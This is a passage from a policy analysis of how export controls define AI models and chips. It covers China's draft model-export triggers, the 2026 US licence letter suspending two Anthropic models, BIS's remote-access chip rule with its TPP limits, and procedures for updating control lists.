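For large models, the draft would restrict exports of weights, key checkpoints (saved copies from during training), source code and other core technology. There are three triggers:

- at least 10^26 floating-point operations of training compute;
- at least 2 trillion parameters;
- a place in the global top ten in public evaluations.

News reports disagreed on how the three triggers fit together. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) combined the data and size tests, describing models trained on important data "and containing at least 2 trillion parameters", or ranking in the top ten. KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* gave the parameter and capability tests but omitted the compute test. ChinaTalk, which quotes the Chinese wording, and both law-firm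 analyses treat the three triggers as alternatives. Jincheng Tongda & Neal also warn that a model outside the "important data" control may still fall under the controls on core technology. This warning would make no sense if the data test were a condition for the others, so the law firms' reading is very probably right.

ChinaTalk found that no released Chinese model had reached 10^26 operations by 20 October, while four had more than 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. The two numerical triggers therefore cover four models when joined by "or", but would cover none if joined by "and".

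#### What stays outside

Whether a developer needs a licence depends on how it supplies the model as well as on the model itself. The commerce ministry explained this in answers to journalists, which the Chinese technology site IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reproduces. For a restricted model, the proposed treatment is:

| What the developer does | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Offers the model through an app, a website, hosted software or an API (a programming interface) | No export licence |
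| Puts a lightweight version on users' own devices | No export licence |
| Runs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | Licence, which may be automatic |
| Delivers the weights to a foreign customer | Licence |
| Publishes the weights for the first time | Licence, normally automatic |
| Shares weights that are already public | No export licence |

The automatic procedures are not available for prohibited technology. The National Law Review points out that the ministry has not defined "lightweight". A compressed version of a leading model can still be very capable, so the term could exempt important exports from control or leave it unclear whether ordinary phone software is controlled.

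The American entry 4E091 exempted published weights. The Chinese draft would require developers to apply before publishing a covered model, although the ministry says it would in effect approve such exports as soon as the developer files. The filing would give officials a record of each release and a chance to intervene. ChinaTalk notes that developers have a reason to publish large models before the rule becomes final, because those models will then already be public.

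#### Registration before export

The draft has had legal effect since the day it appeared. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, exporters must register any of the 40 technologies before they export it, and the duty extends to exports already under way. Registration is a filing, not a request for approval. Exporters have to register when they:

- transfer ownership of the technology abroad;
- license domestic technology for use abroad;
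- come under a foreign owner or controller;
- meet any other condition the ministry announces.

ChinaTalk links the change of owner or controller to Manus, a Chinese agent start-up that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, and a Chinese security review led to the deal's reversal. ChinaTalk also says it knows of no earlier catalogue revision that came with temporary registration, and suggests that officials want data on exports before deciding what to license. This is a reasonable way to test a definition, because for now an over-broad entry only requires exporters to file a form. But exporters must decide for themselves whether a technology is covered, so the draft's unclear terms already matter.

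Comments closed on 15 November, and the ministries had announced no final version by early December. The previous revision took about six months, from a draft in January 2025 to the final catalogue that July (Geopolitechs, *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*, 2025). At that pace, the current revision would become final in spring 2027.

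### Counting parameters

A parameter count suits Chinese models better than a compute threshold does. Chinese companies are short of computing power, and many of their models use only a small share of their parameters for each token. Judging by its name, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion parameters and uses 95 billion of them for each token. It would have to train on about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations.

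A model's parameter count is also easier to verify than its training compute, which is an advantage for a control on exporting weights. Anyone who has the weights can count the parameters, but the file contains no reliable record of how much compute went into training.

Developers choose how many parameters a model has, so a company that planned one with 2 trillion could build one with 1.98 trillion and probably lose very little performance. The count is also open to dispute when a product passes each question to one of several separate models, because the developer could count their parameters separately or together.

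The threshold is also likely to become outdated quickly. The Straits Times reports that Alibaba announced plans in September 2026 for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, and ChinaTalk expects several other Chinese developers to pass 2 trillion with their next releases. Smaller models also keep improving. DeepSeek and Z.ai had no model above 2 trillion parameters in October, but American government evaluators had judged models from both companies to be within about eight months of the frontier. Only the ranking test could have covered those models, and their developers had already published the weights.

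### A place in the world's top ten

The ranking trigger is a relative threshold. Its list has ten places however fast models improve, so it should not become outdated as fixed thresholds do. It could also catch a small, efficient model that falls below both fixed thresholds.

The draft is unclear about which models it covers. Its note, as ChinaTalk quotes it, refers to public evaluations by "mainstream" Chinese and foreign testing organisations and large industrial platforms. A model can qualify through its overall performance, specialised abilities, global call volume, safety, training efficiency "or others". The note does not name a ranking. If four organisations each published a top ten for each of the five named qualities, the rule could cover between ten and 200 models, depending on how much the lists overlapped. The old proposal to tie computer controls to the list of the world's 500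 most powerful machines was clearer, because it relied on one list and one test.

Some of the qualities also have little to do with danger. Call volume measures how much people use a model, so a weak but cheap model could qualify. A developer could also need a licence because it made its model one of the ten safest in the world.

The commerce ministry defends the AI controls mainly on security grounds, such as preventing attacks on critical infrastructure. ChinaTalk thinks the controls on frontier models are mainly meant to protect intellectual property. The ranking test fits that explanation better, because popularity and efficient training are commercial strengths that a government might want to keep at home, but they don't make a model more useful to an attacker.

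A model's status can change even if the number of covered models stays fairly stable. According to The National Law Review, the rule uses the ranking at the time of export. A developer could sign a contract when its model ranks ninth and deliver the same weights two months later when it ranks fourteenth. If an evaluator then revised its test, the model could move back up. In many cases, a company could avoid the trigger by waiting for competitors to release better models. That delay may be acceptable if the government wants to protect a commercial lead, but it helps security only to the extent that foreign buyers can by then get equally capable models elsewhere.

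The test is also weakest for new models, because a model that nobody outside the company has evaluated has no public ranking. Its developer could sell the weights abroad before the first results appeared, unless the model met one of the numerical triggers. Officials could make the test much more workable by naming one ranking and one quality, and by fixing the list of covered models on set dates.

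### One model under each rule

Take a Chinese language model with 2 trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active for each token, trained on 30 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, its training compute is:

6 × (5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 operations

We assume that it has no military or other listed purpose, was not trained on sensitive data, and is not in any top ten. The table includes the 2023 order and entry 4E091 for comparison, although neither is still in force.

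| Rule | Relevant threshold | The model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order | 10^26 operations | 9% of it | Not covered |
| Entry 4E091 | 10^26 operations | 9% of it | Not covered |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | 9% of it | Not covered |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | 9% of it | Not covered |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 operations | 90% of it | No presumption, but the Commission could designate it |
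| US outbound investment rule | 10^23 operations | 90 times | Investors must notify Treasury |
| China's draft | 2 trillion parameters | Exactly at it | Restricted |

Small changes alter several of these results. If the developer removes 1% of the parameters but keeps 50 billion active, the training compute stays the same but the model drops out of the Chinese restriction. If the developer trains the model on 34 trillion tokens instead of 30 trillion, the compute passes 10^25, so the EU's presumption applies and the American rule prohibits investment in the developer instead of requiring a notice. If the 30 trillion tokens are mostly biological sequences, the American prohibition applies without any extra training, and the compute would have been 90 times the reporting threshold in Biden's order.

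A second model, the earlier example with 400 billion parameters, takes 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train, four times as many as the first. The EU would presume that it poses systemic risk, and the United States would prohibit investment in its developer. But it has a fifth of the parameters and about a third of the compute that China's draft specifies, so neither numerical threshold would require its developer to get a licence to sell the weights abroad. The American investment rule is stricter on the second model and the Chinese draft is stricter on the first, although both governments are trying to cover the most advanced AI.

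## Rules that name a product, a user or a use

When field names and thresholds cover the wrong items, a government can name the product, user or use that worries it instead of describing a class of technology. Such a rule fits the case officials have in mind, but companies may get less warning, officials may treat similar products differently, and exporters may find it harder to predict when they will need a licence.

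Governments have long restricted exports to named users. The US Commerce Department's Entity List names companies and other organisations that exporters may not supply without a licence, even with items that most other buyers can get without one. In June 2026 the German manufacturer Bosch agreed to pay $36 million for sending Huawei and its affiliates about $72 million of sensors and car software without the necessary licence, according to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026). The sensors are common parts in phones and cars, so the violation depended on the buyer. A published list is easy to search, but a listed company can buy through an affiliate that is not on it. In September 2025 BIS moved to extend the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones.

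Officials can also single out a product, usually by privately instructing the company that makes it. An is-informed letter tells a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The Commerce Department has used these letters fairly regularly for chips and chip-making equipment bound for China. The 2025 restriction on Nvidia's H20 also began with a notice to the company. According to Just Security, the government does not publish is-informed letters, which often precede a public restriction.

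| What the government names | Notice | Equal treatment | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A product, in a private letter | Only the recipient is told | Competitors with similar products are free to sell them | Low, since a letter can arrive at any time |
| A user, on a published list | Public | Every seller faces the same list | High, until officials add a name |
| A use, in a general rule | Public | Every seller faces the same rule | Depends on what the seller can learn about its customers |

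### A classified test for AI models

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, singles out AI models by their ability in cyber operations. It calls them "covered frontier models" but gives no figure for training compute or parameters. The order gave officials 60 days to develop classified benchmarks and determine the level of ability at which a model is covered. The director of the National Security Agency makes that determination after consulting other officials.

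The order also called for a voluntary framework that lets developers ask the government whether a model in development is covered. Developers can give officials access to the model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners.

A test of ability avoids the main fault of compute thresholds, because it can cover a small, efficient model that performs well. Keeping the test secret also makes it harder for a developer to train a model to score just below the limit. But the developer then can't work out whether its model is covered and has to ask. This is a minor drawback in a voluntary scheme, and the order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models.

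### The letter of 12 June

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export law to require a licence for two named models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Their developer, Anthropic, had recently released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards meant to block cybersecurity tasks.

Anthropic received the letter on Friday 12 June. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required the company to obtain a licence before exporting either model to any destination or to any "foreign person", and warned of civil and criminal penalties, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. American regulations treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the country as a "deemed export" to that person's home country.

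The letter cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in an analysis on Mondaq (2026):

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the US Code allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. This is the part of the 2018 export control act that led to BIS's notice on 14 fields.
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

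Anthropic disabled both models for every customer that night because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Americans therefore lost access too, although the order was about foreigners. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised other developers and their customers to consider whether they needed their own controls to check users' nationality.

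The government did not publicly explain the order at the time. The legal grounds it chose suggest that it feared foreign military intelligence services would use the models, and Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (2026), the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless sets out the case for acting quickly, in which the cautious course is to stop foreign access first and settle the technical questions afterwards. A letter suits that approach because it takes effect immediately, whereas officials need time to draft a new list entry.

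In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had reviewed what it believed was the evidence and found that other publicly available models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the same level of ability. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt almost all new releases. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

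Anthropic had a commercial interest in this argument, but if its comparison was right, the order removed two products from the market while a competitor still offered the ability that worried officials. However, the comparison covered only the ability that Anthropic had seen demonstrated, and Mythos 5 could have been more dangerous in other ways. Outsiders could not settle the matter because the government had not published its evidence.

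### From named products to named customers

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 without a licence but did not release Fable 5. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, reports that an annex named the partners and that the permission included their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Anthropic described the partners as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

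Access to Mythos 5 was now limited to a list of customers, with no public criteria for joining it. OpenAI also limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners, at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, supported extensive testing but objected to "the government picking the customers", according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*.

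Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. According to Lutnick's letter, the company had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on releases of these and future models. Lutnick wrote on X that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports. The order of 2 June expressly did not authorise mandatory preclearance, but by the end of the month Anthropic had gone through something close to it and had made commitments about future models that no published rule imposed on its competitors.

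### Whether access to a model is an export

Customers used Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by sending requests to Anthropic's computers and receiving answers, without ever receiving the model weights. Reddie describes this as access to a capability crossing the border while the technology stays in the country. The short-lived control on model weights had not restricted this kind of use, but officials now treated it as an export.

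Lawyers doubted that the law allowed this, partly because BIS had advised in opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software on a remote server was not an export. According to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the advice applied if users could not download the software and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. Many companies had relied on the opinions, which were still on the BIS website in June 2026.

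The controlled item was also unclear. Export law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use something else, and the letter did not identify what the models were necessary for. The government could have argued that particular answers from the models contained controlled technical information, since a model plainly releases each answer to a user. An essay in the Harvard Law Review considers this argument but notes that the letter covered the models themselves and that BIS does not count merely potential access to information as a release.

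Mayer Brown raises two more difficulties in its analysis on Mondaq. The provision on military intelligence applies to particular countries, but the letter covered every foreigner, including citizens of allies. The firm also infers that BIS did not already have power over remote access, because Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would grant it. The inference is reasonable but not decisive, since legislators sometimes confirm a power that an agency may already have.

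Lawyers disagreed about whether the order was lawful. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) called the legal authority "plausible" but the facts murky. The power to set interim controls on emerging technology is broad, and export law has long applied to software and knowledge as well as goods. On balance, the government had a fair argument that a model can be a controlled item, but a much weaker one that using it through a website is an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but the order has since been withdrawn, which may leave the court with little to decide.

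Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead have put models of concern in the temporary 0Y521 series, which it used for geospatial imagery software in 2020. That would have given every developer the same notice of the same control. But BIS would first have needed technical criteria for the dangerous models, and the lack of such criteria was a reason to name two products. A list entry would also have left the question about access open.

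R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* makes a more general criticism, that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint. This is too broad for a model that runs on its developer's servers. Anthropic was able to shut off access within hours, but had difficulty telling users apart.

### The remote access rule of November 2026

Renting a chip raises much the same question as using a model online, because the customer gets the benefit of the hardware without receiving it. BIS restricted such rentals in its interim rule of 19 November, which requires a licence if all of these conditions apply:

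- the item is an advanced chip, a computer containing one, or related software or technology;
- its destination is a data centre outside the United States;
- the data centre provides, or will provide, companies based in listed countries with more than 12 million aggregate TPP;
- the supplier knows this, or is aware of a high probability of it.

TPP is the measure of processing speed in the chip entry 3A090, and aggregate TPP is the sum for a group of chips. BIS allows no licence exceptions and reviews applications case by case.

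BIS attached the requirement to the hardware, which gives it a firmer legal basis than the June letter because a chip is clearly an item that someone can export. The rule also applies after delivery. If a data centre in Malaysia buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the limit, the operator needs a licence, because BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country. Data centres that already provided such access have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence if they want to continue. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has authority for every part of the rule, and points out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act.

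#### What 12 million TPP amounts to

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 is just under 758. The limit is therefore 757 H100s, and the 758th takes a data centre over it. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) makes the same calculation for newer chips:

| Chip | TPP | Number needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
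| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

The new limit, equivalent to about 757 H100s, is a small part of a modern data centre's computing power. Four of Nvidia's GB300 racks, each with 72 B300 chips, exceed it. Renting 757 H100s at $2 an hour each costs about $13 million a year. At the speed Meta achieved with Llama 3.1, they would take a little over a year to perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and about five and a half months to match the main training of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek's older V3 was trained on 2,048 H800s, whose combined performance was about 2.7 times the new limit.

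The abandoned diffusion rule of 2025 let a customer in most countries buy 26.9 million TPP a year under an exception for small orders. The new figure is less than half that, though it measures access, not purchases.

Like the earlier thresholds, this fixed total will cover more ordinary businesses as chips improve, while better training methods let companies below it produce more capable models. The rule also limits only how much computing power a company can use at once, so a company that rents 757 H100s for three years stays below the limit and can do three times as much training as it could in one year.

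TPP still leaves out memory bandwidth, so the limit allows as many H200s as H100s, although the H200 reads its memory 43% faster.

#### Linked data centres

The limit applies to one data centre or to several "linked" ones. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), sites are linked if they share resources, balance workloads or copy data between them so that they work as a unified whole, and a digital connection is enough. If a Chinese company rents 400 H100s in Thailand and 400 in Japan, each site provides about 6.3 million TPP and the two together provide about 12.7 million, so the supplier needs a licence if the sites are linked.

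This is a clear improvement on Biden's 2023 reporting order, which counted only machines in a single data centre. But cloud companies routinely connect their sites, sometimes just to copy data for backup, which is different from training one model in two places. An operator with sites in ten countries may have trouble deciding which of them to count together.

The law firms also describe the sum differently. WilmerHale describes it as the access that covered "companies" receive, and Katten as the computing power provided to one company. If ten unrelated Chinese start-ups each rented 80 H100s, their combined access would exceed the limit under WilmerHale's description, but each start-up would be far below it under Katten's.

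#### The headquarters test

A customer counts towards the limit if it, or its ultimate parent company, has its headquarters in Macau or one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo. These include China, Russia and Iran, but also Haiti and Lebanon. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore is covered, because companies could otherwise escape the rule by opening an office abroad. BIS had long used the same test for physical shipments. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed the test still applied while BIS was not enforcing the diffusion rule.

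A supplier can usually establish where a customer is headquartered more easily than what the customer intends. BIS's May 2025 policy depended more on purpose than the new rule does. In it, BIS warned suppliers that training AI models for companies based in China or other embargoed countries could indicate weapons or military-intelligence work, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Under the new rule, a supplier does not need to guess whether a Chinese customer's model will have a military use.

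The boundary is less clear for companies that move or restructure, as Manus did. To stop companies from using restructurings and spin-offs to avoid the rule, BIS expects suppliers to obtain checks on whether listed-country persons own or control a customer, even indirectly. Holland & Knight reads this as extending the meaning of "ultimate parent" beyond ownership to control. A company register that lists shareholders will not necessarily show who makes the decisions.

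The test also depends on whom the work is for. A Japanese company's chip rental can count towards the limit if the company is training a model for a Chinese client. But the rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have not left the country. A Chinese company could therefore rent 10,000 chips in Virginia without this rule applying.

#### The exemption for recommender systems

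BIS exempted computing power used only for "commercial recommender systems", which rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, such as the videos in a social media feed. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for this, and must base its suggestions on user behaviour, past transactions or the features of the items. The supplier must also file a report with BIS.

The exemption covers a large and mostly harmless use of AI chips, and it probably matters a lot to companies such as ByteDance. China did the opposite in 2020 and restricted exports of the same technology. Chinese officials wanted to control a valuable commercial asset, while American officials wanted to exclude a use they did not consider dangerous. Because their aims differed, neither choice shows that the other was wrong.

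Like any sector-based definition, the exemption needs a boundary, and it excludes systems that generate new content. A shop's program that ranks shoes can qualify, but one that also writes a sentence explaining why the customer might like them probably cannot. Some recent recommenders use a language model to interpret product descriptions but show the customer only a ranked list. According to WilmerHale, the exclusion covers systems designed or used to generate new content, so these recommenders might still qualify. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) describes a wider exclusion that covers any system incorporating a generative model, which would rule them out.

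The word "exclusively" is also hard to apply in practice, because a company can switch rented chips from ranking videos to training a chatbot overnight without changing the hardware or the contract. A data centre that doesn't inspect its customers' work would have to rely on what they say about it.

### What suppliers have to find out

A company that supplies chips to a data centre must now obtain information about how the data centre checks its own customers, and be able to show that information to BIS. If the data centre refuses or cannot provide enough, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. Even when no licence is needed, the supplier must warn the recipient that a later change of use may require one, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing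 Power* (2026).

Suppliers also have to consider an older rule from 2023 on chips exported "for an entity" based in a listed country. BIS now maintains that this always covered data centres where such a company was the main remote user, with more than half of the computing power. Two examples show how the tests differ:

- a Chinese company rents 300 of the 400 H100s in a small data centre, which is only 4.7 million TPP but 75% of the capacity, so the older rule applies;
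- a Chinese company rents 1,000 of the 100,000 H100s in a large data centre, which is only 1% of the capacity but 15.8 million TPP, so the new rule applies.

BIS thinks companies that had read the 2023 rule more narrowly should report their own violations. Their reading was reasonable, because BIS had published opinions that providing computing capacity was not an export. The rule also lets BIS notify a supplier by "is-informed" letter that it needs a licence for specified items, even if the supplier has done all the checks.

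The rule requires extra checks on customers, but it is much more precise than a control on the chips alone. The data-centre rule does not require a licence when a German carmaker rents 10,000 H100s in Norway, whereas the diffusion rule would have required one for most large exports of the same chips to most countries. The extra checks seem reasonable for customers that rent hundreds of chips directly, because a data centre has contracts with them and good commercial reasons to know who they are. Anthropic, by contrast, would have had to determine the nationality of a vast number of individual users in one evening.

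The checks are much less reliable when a Chinese company rents through an intermediary or spreads its work over many small accounts. Honest suppliers may then turn away legitimate customers because they cannot prove that no Chinese company is behind them, while a determined buyer can avoid detection by renting through a company with no visible Chinese owner. BIS could reduce the burden by publishing a standard set of checks that protects any supplier who completes them, and by requiring suppliers to look more closely only at customers that rent a substantial share of the 12 million TPP.

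## How definitions are kept up to date

The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic took effect on the day it arrived. Changing a general definition usually takes longer, because other people have to agree to it or at least receive notice. The main procedures compare like this:

| Definition | Who decides | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| US list entry, by interim rule | BIS, with other agencies | In force on publication or soon after |
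| US computer limits, under a 1997 law | The President, after notice to Congress | 180 days' notice, later 60 |
| EU dual-use list | The Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | About six to seven months after member states accept a commitment |
| Wassenaar lists | All 42 members | At least a year, sometimes three or more |
| EU AI Act compute threshold | The Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Up to three months for objections, which either can double; not yet used |
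| California's SB 53 | The legislature, after yearly recommendations | Not yet used |

### The Wassenaar cycle

A Wassenaar member that wants to change a list fills in a form with thirteen sections, including the proposed wording, a technical justification and a review date. In Evans's account, members upload their proposals, about 60 in an average year, in early March. Experts discuss them for two weeks in June and poll each state on its position. Over the summer, working groups look for parameters and values that every state can accept. The experts meet again in the autumn and send agreed changes to the annual plenary. An unspoken rule requires members to withdraw and rewrite a proposal that has been under consideration for three years.

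The lists are politically but not legally binding, as SIPRI notes, so each state must then change its own rules. This can take almost a year if officials have to translate the text or fit it into a different list. Evans estimates that computer limits once took around two years to go from proposal to national law, during which computer performance roughly doubled. A limit proposed at twice the speed of an ordinary computer would therefore have covered ordinary computers by the time it took effect.

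Any member can block a change, and some blocked every change in a given year to make a wider political point. The pandemic also interrupted the cycle, and the late 2022 plenary was the first since 2019, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022). Russia has been the main obstacle since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine that year, and SIPRI reports that it has vetoed new entries in three of the four main export control regimes.

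Despite the deadlock, the members can still correct some thresholds that catch ordinary industrial goods, but they have been unable to add several newer technologies. In December 2025 they updated entries on lasers and cameras and removed underwater vision systems, which they considered to have no military significance, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). The National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) explains that the regimes' recent changes also raised the limit for rechargeable battery cells from 350 to 500 watt-hours per kilogram.

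The Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological items and does not include Russia, recently lowered its threshold for controlling automated DNA and RNA synthesisers from those that can build chains of more than 1,500 bases to those that can build more than 500. One change in a narrower field is thin evidence, but it fits the view that Russia's veto is a bigger obstacle than the technical difficulty of drafting.

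### Matching controls outside the consensus

Some states first acted under their national laws. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan each restricted exports of chip-making equipment that no multilateral list covered (Allen and Goldston, 2025, *U.S. Allies’ Export Controls*). The Dutch government relied on a provision of EU law that lets a member state control unlisted items for public security reasons.

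In September 2024 the United States offered other governments an incentive to adopt the same definitions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) introduced controls on semiconductor, quantum and additive manufacturing items. The rule added 18 list entries with worldwide licence requirements, with an exception for countries that had equivalent controls, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Issues New Controls on Quantum Computing, Advanced Technologies* (2024). CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, whose title refers to cooperation among most Wassenaar members without Russia, counted eleven countries that had adopted or announced their own controls, including Japan, Australia and nine in Europe.

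The EU followed in 2025. Its law lets the Commission amend the dual-use list only in line with commitments that member states have accepted as members of the international regimes or through treaties. On 23 May, all the member states told the Commission that they had accepted further commitments "as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", although Wassenaar had not added the items to its own list. The Commission decided that this was enough to amend the EU list. Its reading is generous but defensible, because the law refers to what member states have accepted, not to what all of Wassenaar's members have agreed.

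*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) came into force on 15 November, just under six months after the member states' message. It introduced a "500 series" of EU-only entries, which includes quantum computers and chips with a TPP of at least 6,000. The United Kingdom adopted similar entries on 16 December, according to EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025).

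*Technical Proposals*, an undated annex of entries meant to supplement the Wassenaar controls, shows a performance test replacing a field name. It marks an older entry for "neural network integrated circuits" as not used since 2025 and defines advanced chips by the same TPP formula as the American rules.

The EU's TPP limit of 6,000 left out Nvidia's A100, which has a TPP of 4,992. A second update, in force since 20 November 2026, added data-centre chips with a TPP from 1,600 to below 6,000 if their performance density is at least 5.92. The A100's density is 6.04, so the list now covers it. The United States had used the same density figure since November 2023. The three-year delay probably mattered little for Nvidia's chips, because American rules already restricted them, but it could have mattered for a European chip that American law didn't cover.

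The lists still differ. The American entry covers Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card, which has a TPP of about 5,300, but the European entry does not, because it exempts chips of that speed if they are not designed for data centres. The Quantum Insider's *Western Quantum Export Controls Are Evolving Into an Industrial Strategy* (2026) describes the allied controls on quantum technology as largely harmonised but legally separate. Exporters therefore have to check each country's list, and a government can revise its own without waiting for the others.

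### American procedures

The 2018 export control act exempts BIS from the usual American requirement to publish a draft rule and consider comments before adopting it. BIS can therefore bind exporters with an interim final rule and take comments afterwards. It did so for chips in October 2022 and for remote access in November 2026. It also accepted comments on the September 2024 rule for 60 days after publication, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS issues rule on implementation of export controls on several advanced technologies* (2024). The disadvantage is that companies find mistakes in a rule only once it applies to them.

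Section 1758 of the same act sets a slower procedure for emerging and foundational technologies. Officials must consider whether other countries are developing the technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether the control would limit its spread abroad. They must also invite public comment. The State Department then proposes the control to an international regime, and if the regime has not adopted it within three years, officials may decide whether to keep it as an American control. Considering foreign development is useful, but the procedure assumes that a regime can reach agreement.

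The 1997 law on computers deliberately slowed changes to export limits. Before a new limit could take effect for countries such as China and India, the President had to send Congress a report on foreign availability, military uses and the effect on national security, then wait 180 days. Congress later cut the wait to 60 days. If computer performance doubled every two years, ordinary machines became about 19% faster during the longer wait and 6% during the shorter one. The wait also gave Congress's auditors time to examine the President's reasons, and they found several weak.

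No equivalent law covers AI chips, so BIS could publish its new review limits for chips like the H200 a month after President Trump announced the change.

### Powers to change the AI thresholds

The EU AI Act directs the Commission to amend the threshold of 10^25 operations when necessary to reflect the state of the art, such as more efficient algorithms or hardware. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators. By early December 2026, it had issued guidelines on how to count training compute but had not changed the threshold.

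The Act doesn't specify whether the threshold should go up or down, and either change would make one kind of error worse. The Commission can also designate individual models, which makes changing the threshold less urgent. But because the threshold has no fixed review date, the Commission can put off the decision indefinitely.

California must review its definitions every year but cannot change them quickly. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend any updates to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" by 1 January 2027 and every year after. The department must consider, among other things, whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them and whether outsiders can verify this. Only the legislature can change the definitions, and it had not done so by early December 2026. An ordinary bill passed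 in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. Over a year, the compute needed for a given capability may fall by a factor of three or more; the earlier study that Ho co-wrote found a threefold annual fall.

### Six drafting remedies

#### Scheduled review

A review date makes officials look at a definition even when nobody is lobbying for a change. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which maintains lists of nuclear and related dual-use items, had left one list largely unchanged since the 1970s and another since the 1990s. According to Evans, its members then reviewed both lists from 2010 to 2013, considered about 120 proposals and approved 54, but removed few items.

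Reviews take up the time of a small number of experts, and companies may postpone investments while they wait for the result. A review also has little effect if nobody has to act on it, which is the weakness of California's system. Reviews work better when officials must either amend the definition or publish their reasons for keeping it.

#### Expiry dates

An expiry date removes an outdated control unless officials renew it. BIS's temporary entry on geospatial imagery software worked this way. But a useful control may also lapse because officials are busy or can't agree. Expiry dates would be especially risky in the Wassenaar Arrangement. A member can already block new controls there, and with expiry dates it could also remove existing ones by refusing to renew them.

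The Commission's power to amend the EU dual-use list lasts five years at a time but can continue by tacit extension. The first term ended in September 2026, and the Commission had to report on its use of the power nine months before then. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) is dated 24 July, more than seven months late. According to Mondaq's *EU Updates Annex I To The Dual-use Regulation* (2026), the Commission adopted the 2026 list on 14 September. This was a few days after the first term ended, so without tacit extension, a late report could have delayed the list.

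#### Automatic indexing

Indexing changes a threshold by a formula. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have adjusted its spending thresholds for inflation, but none of the main computer, chip or model controls has raised a performance limit in this way. A formula for processing speed could follow the average speed of new chips. Exporters could then calculate limits in advance, and officials would not need to write a new rule for each change. But the limit would rise even if the additional speed made weapons design much easier.

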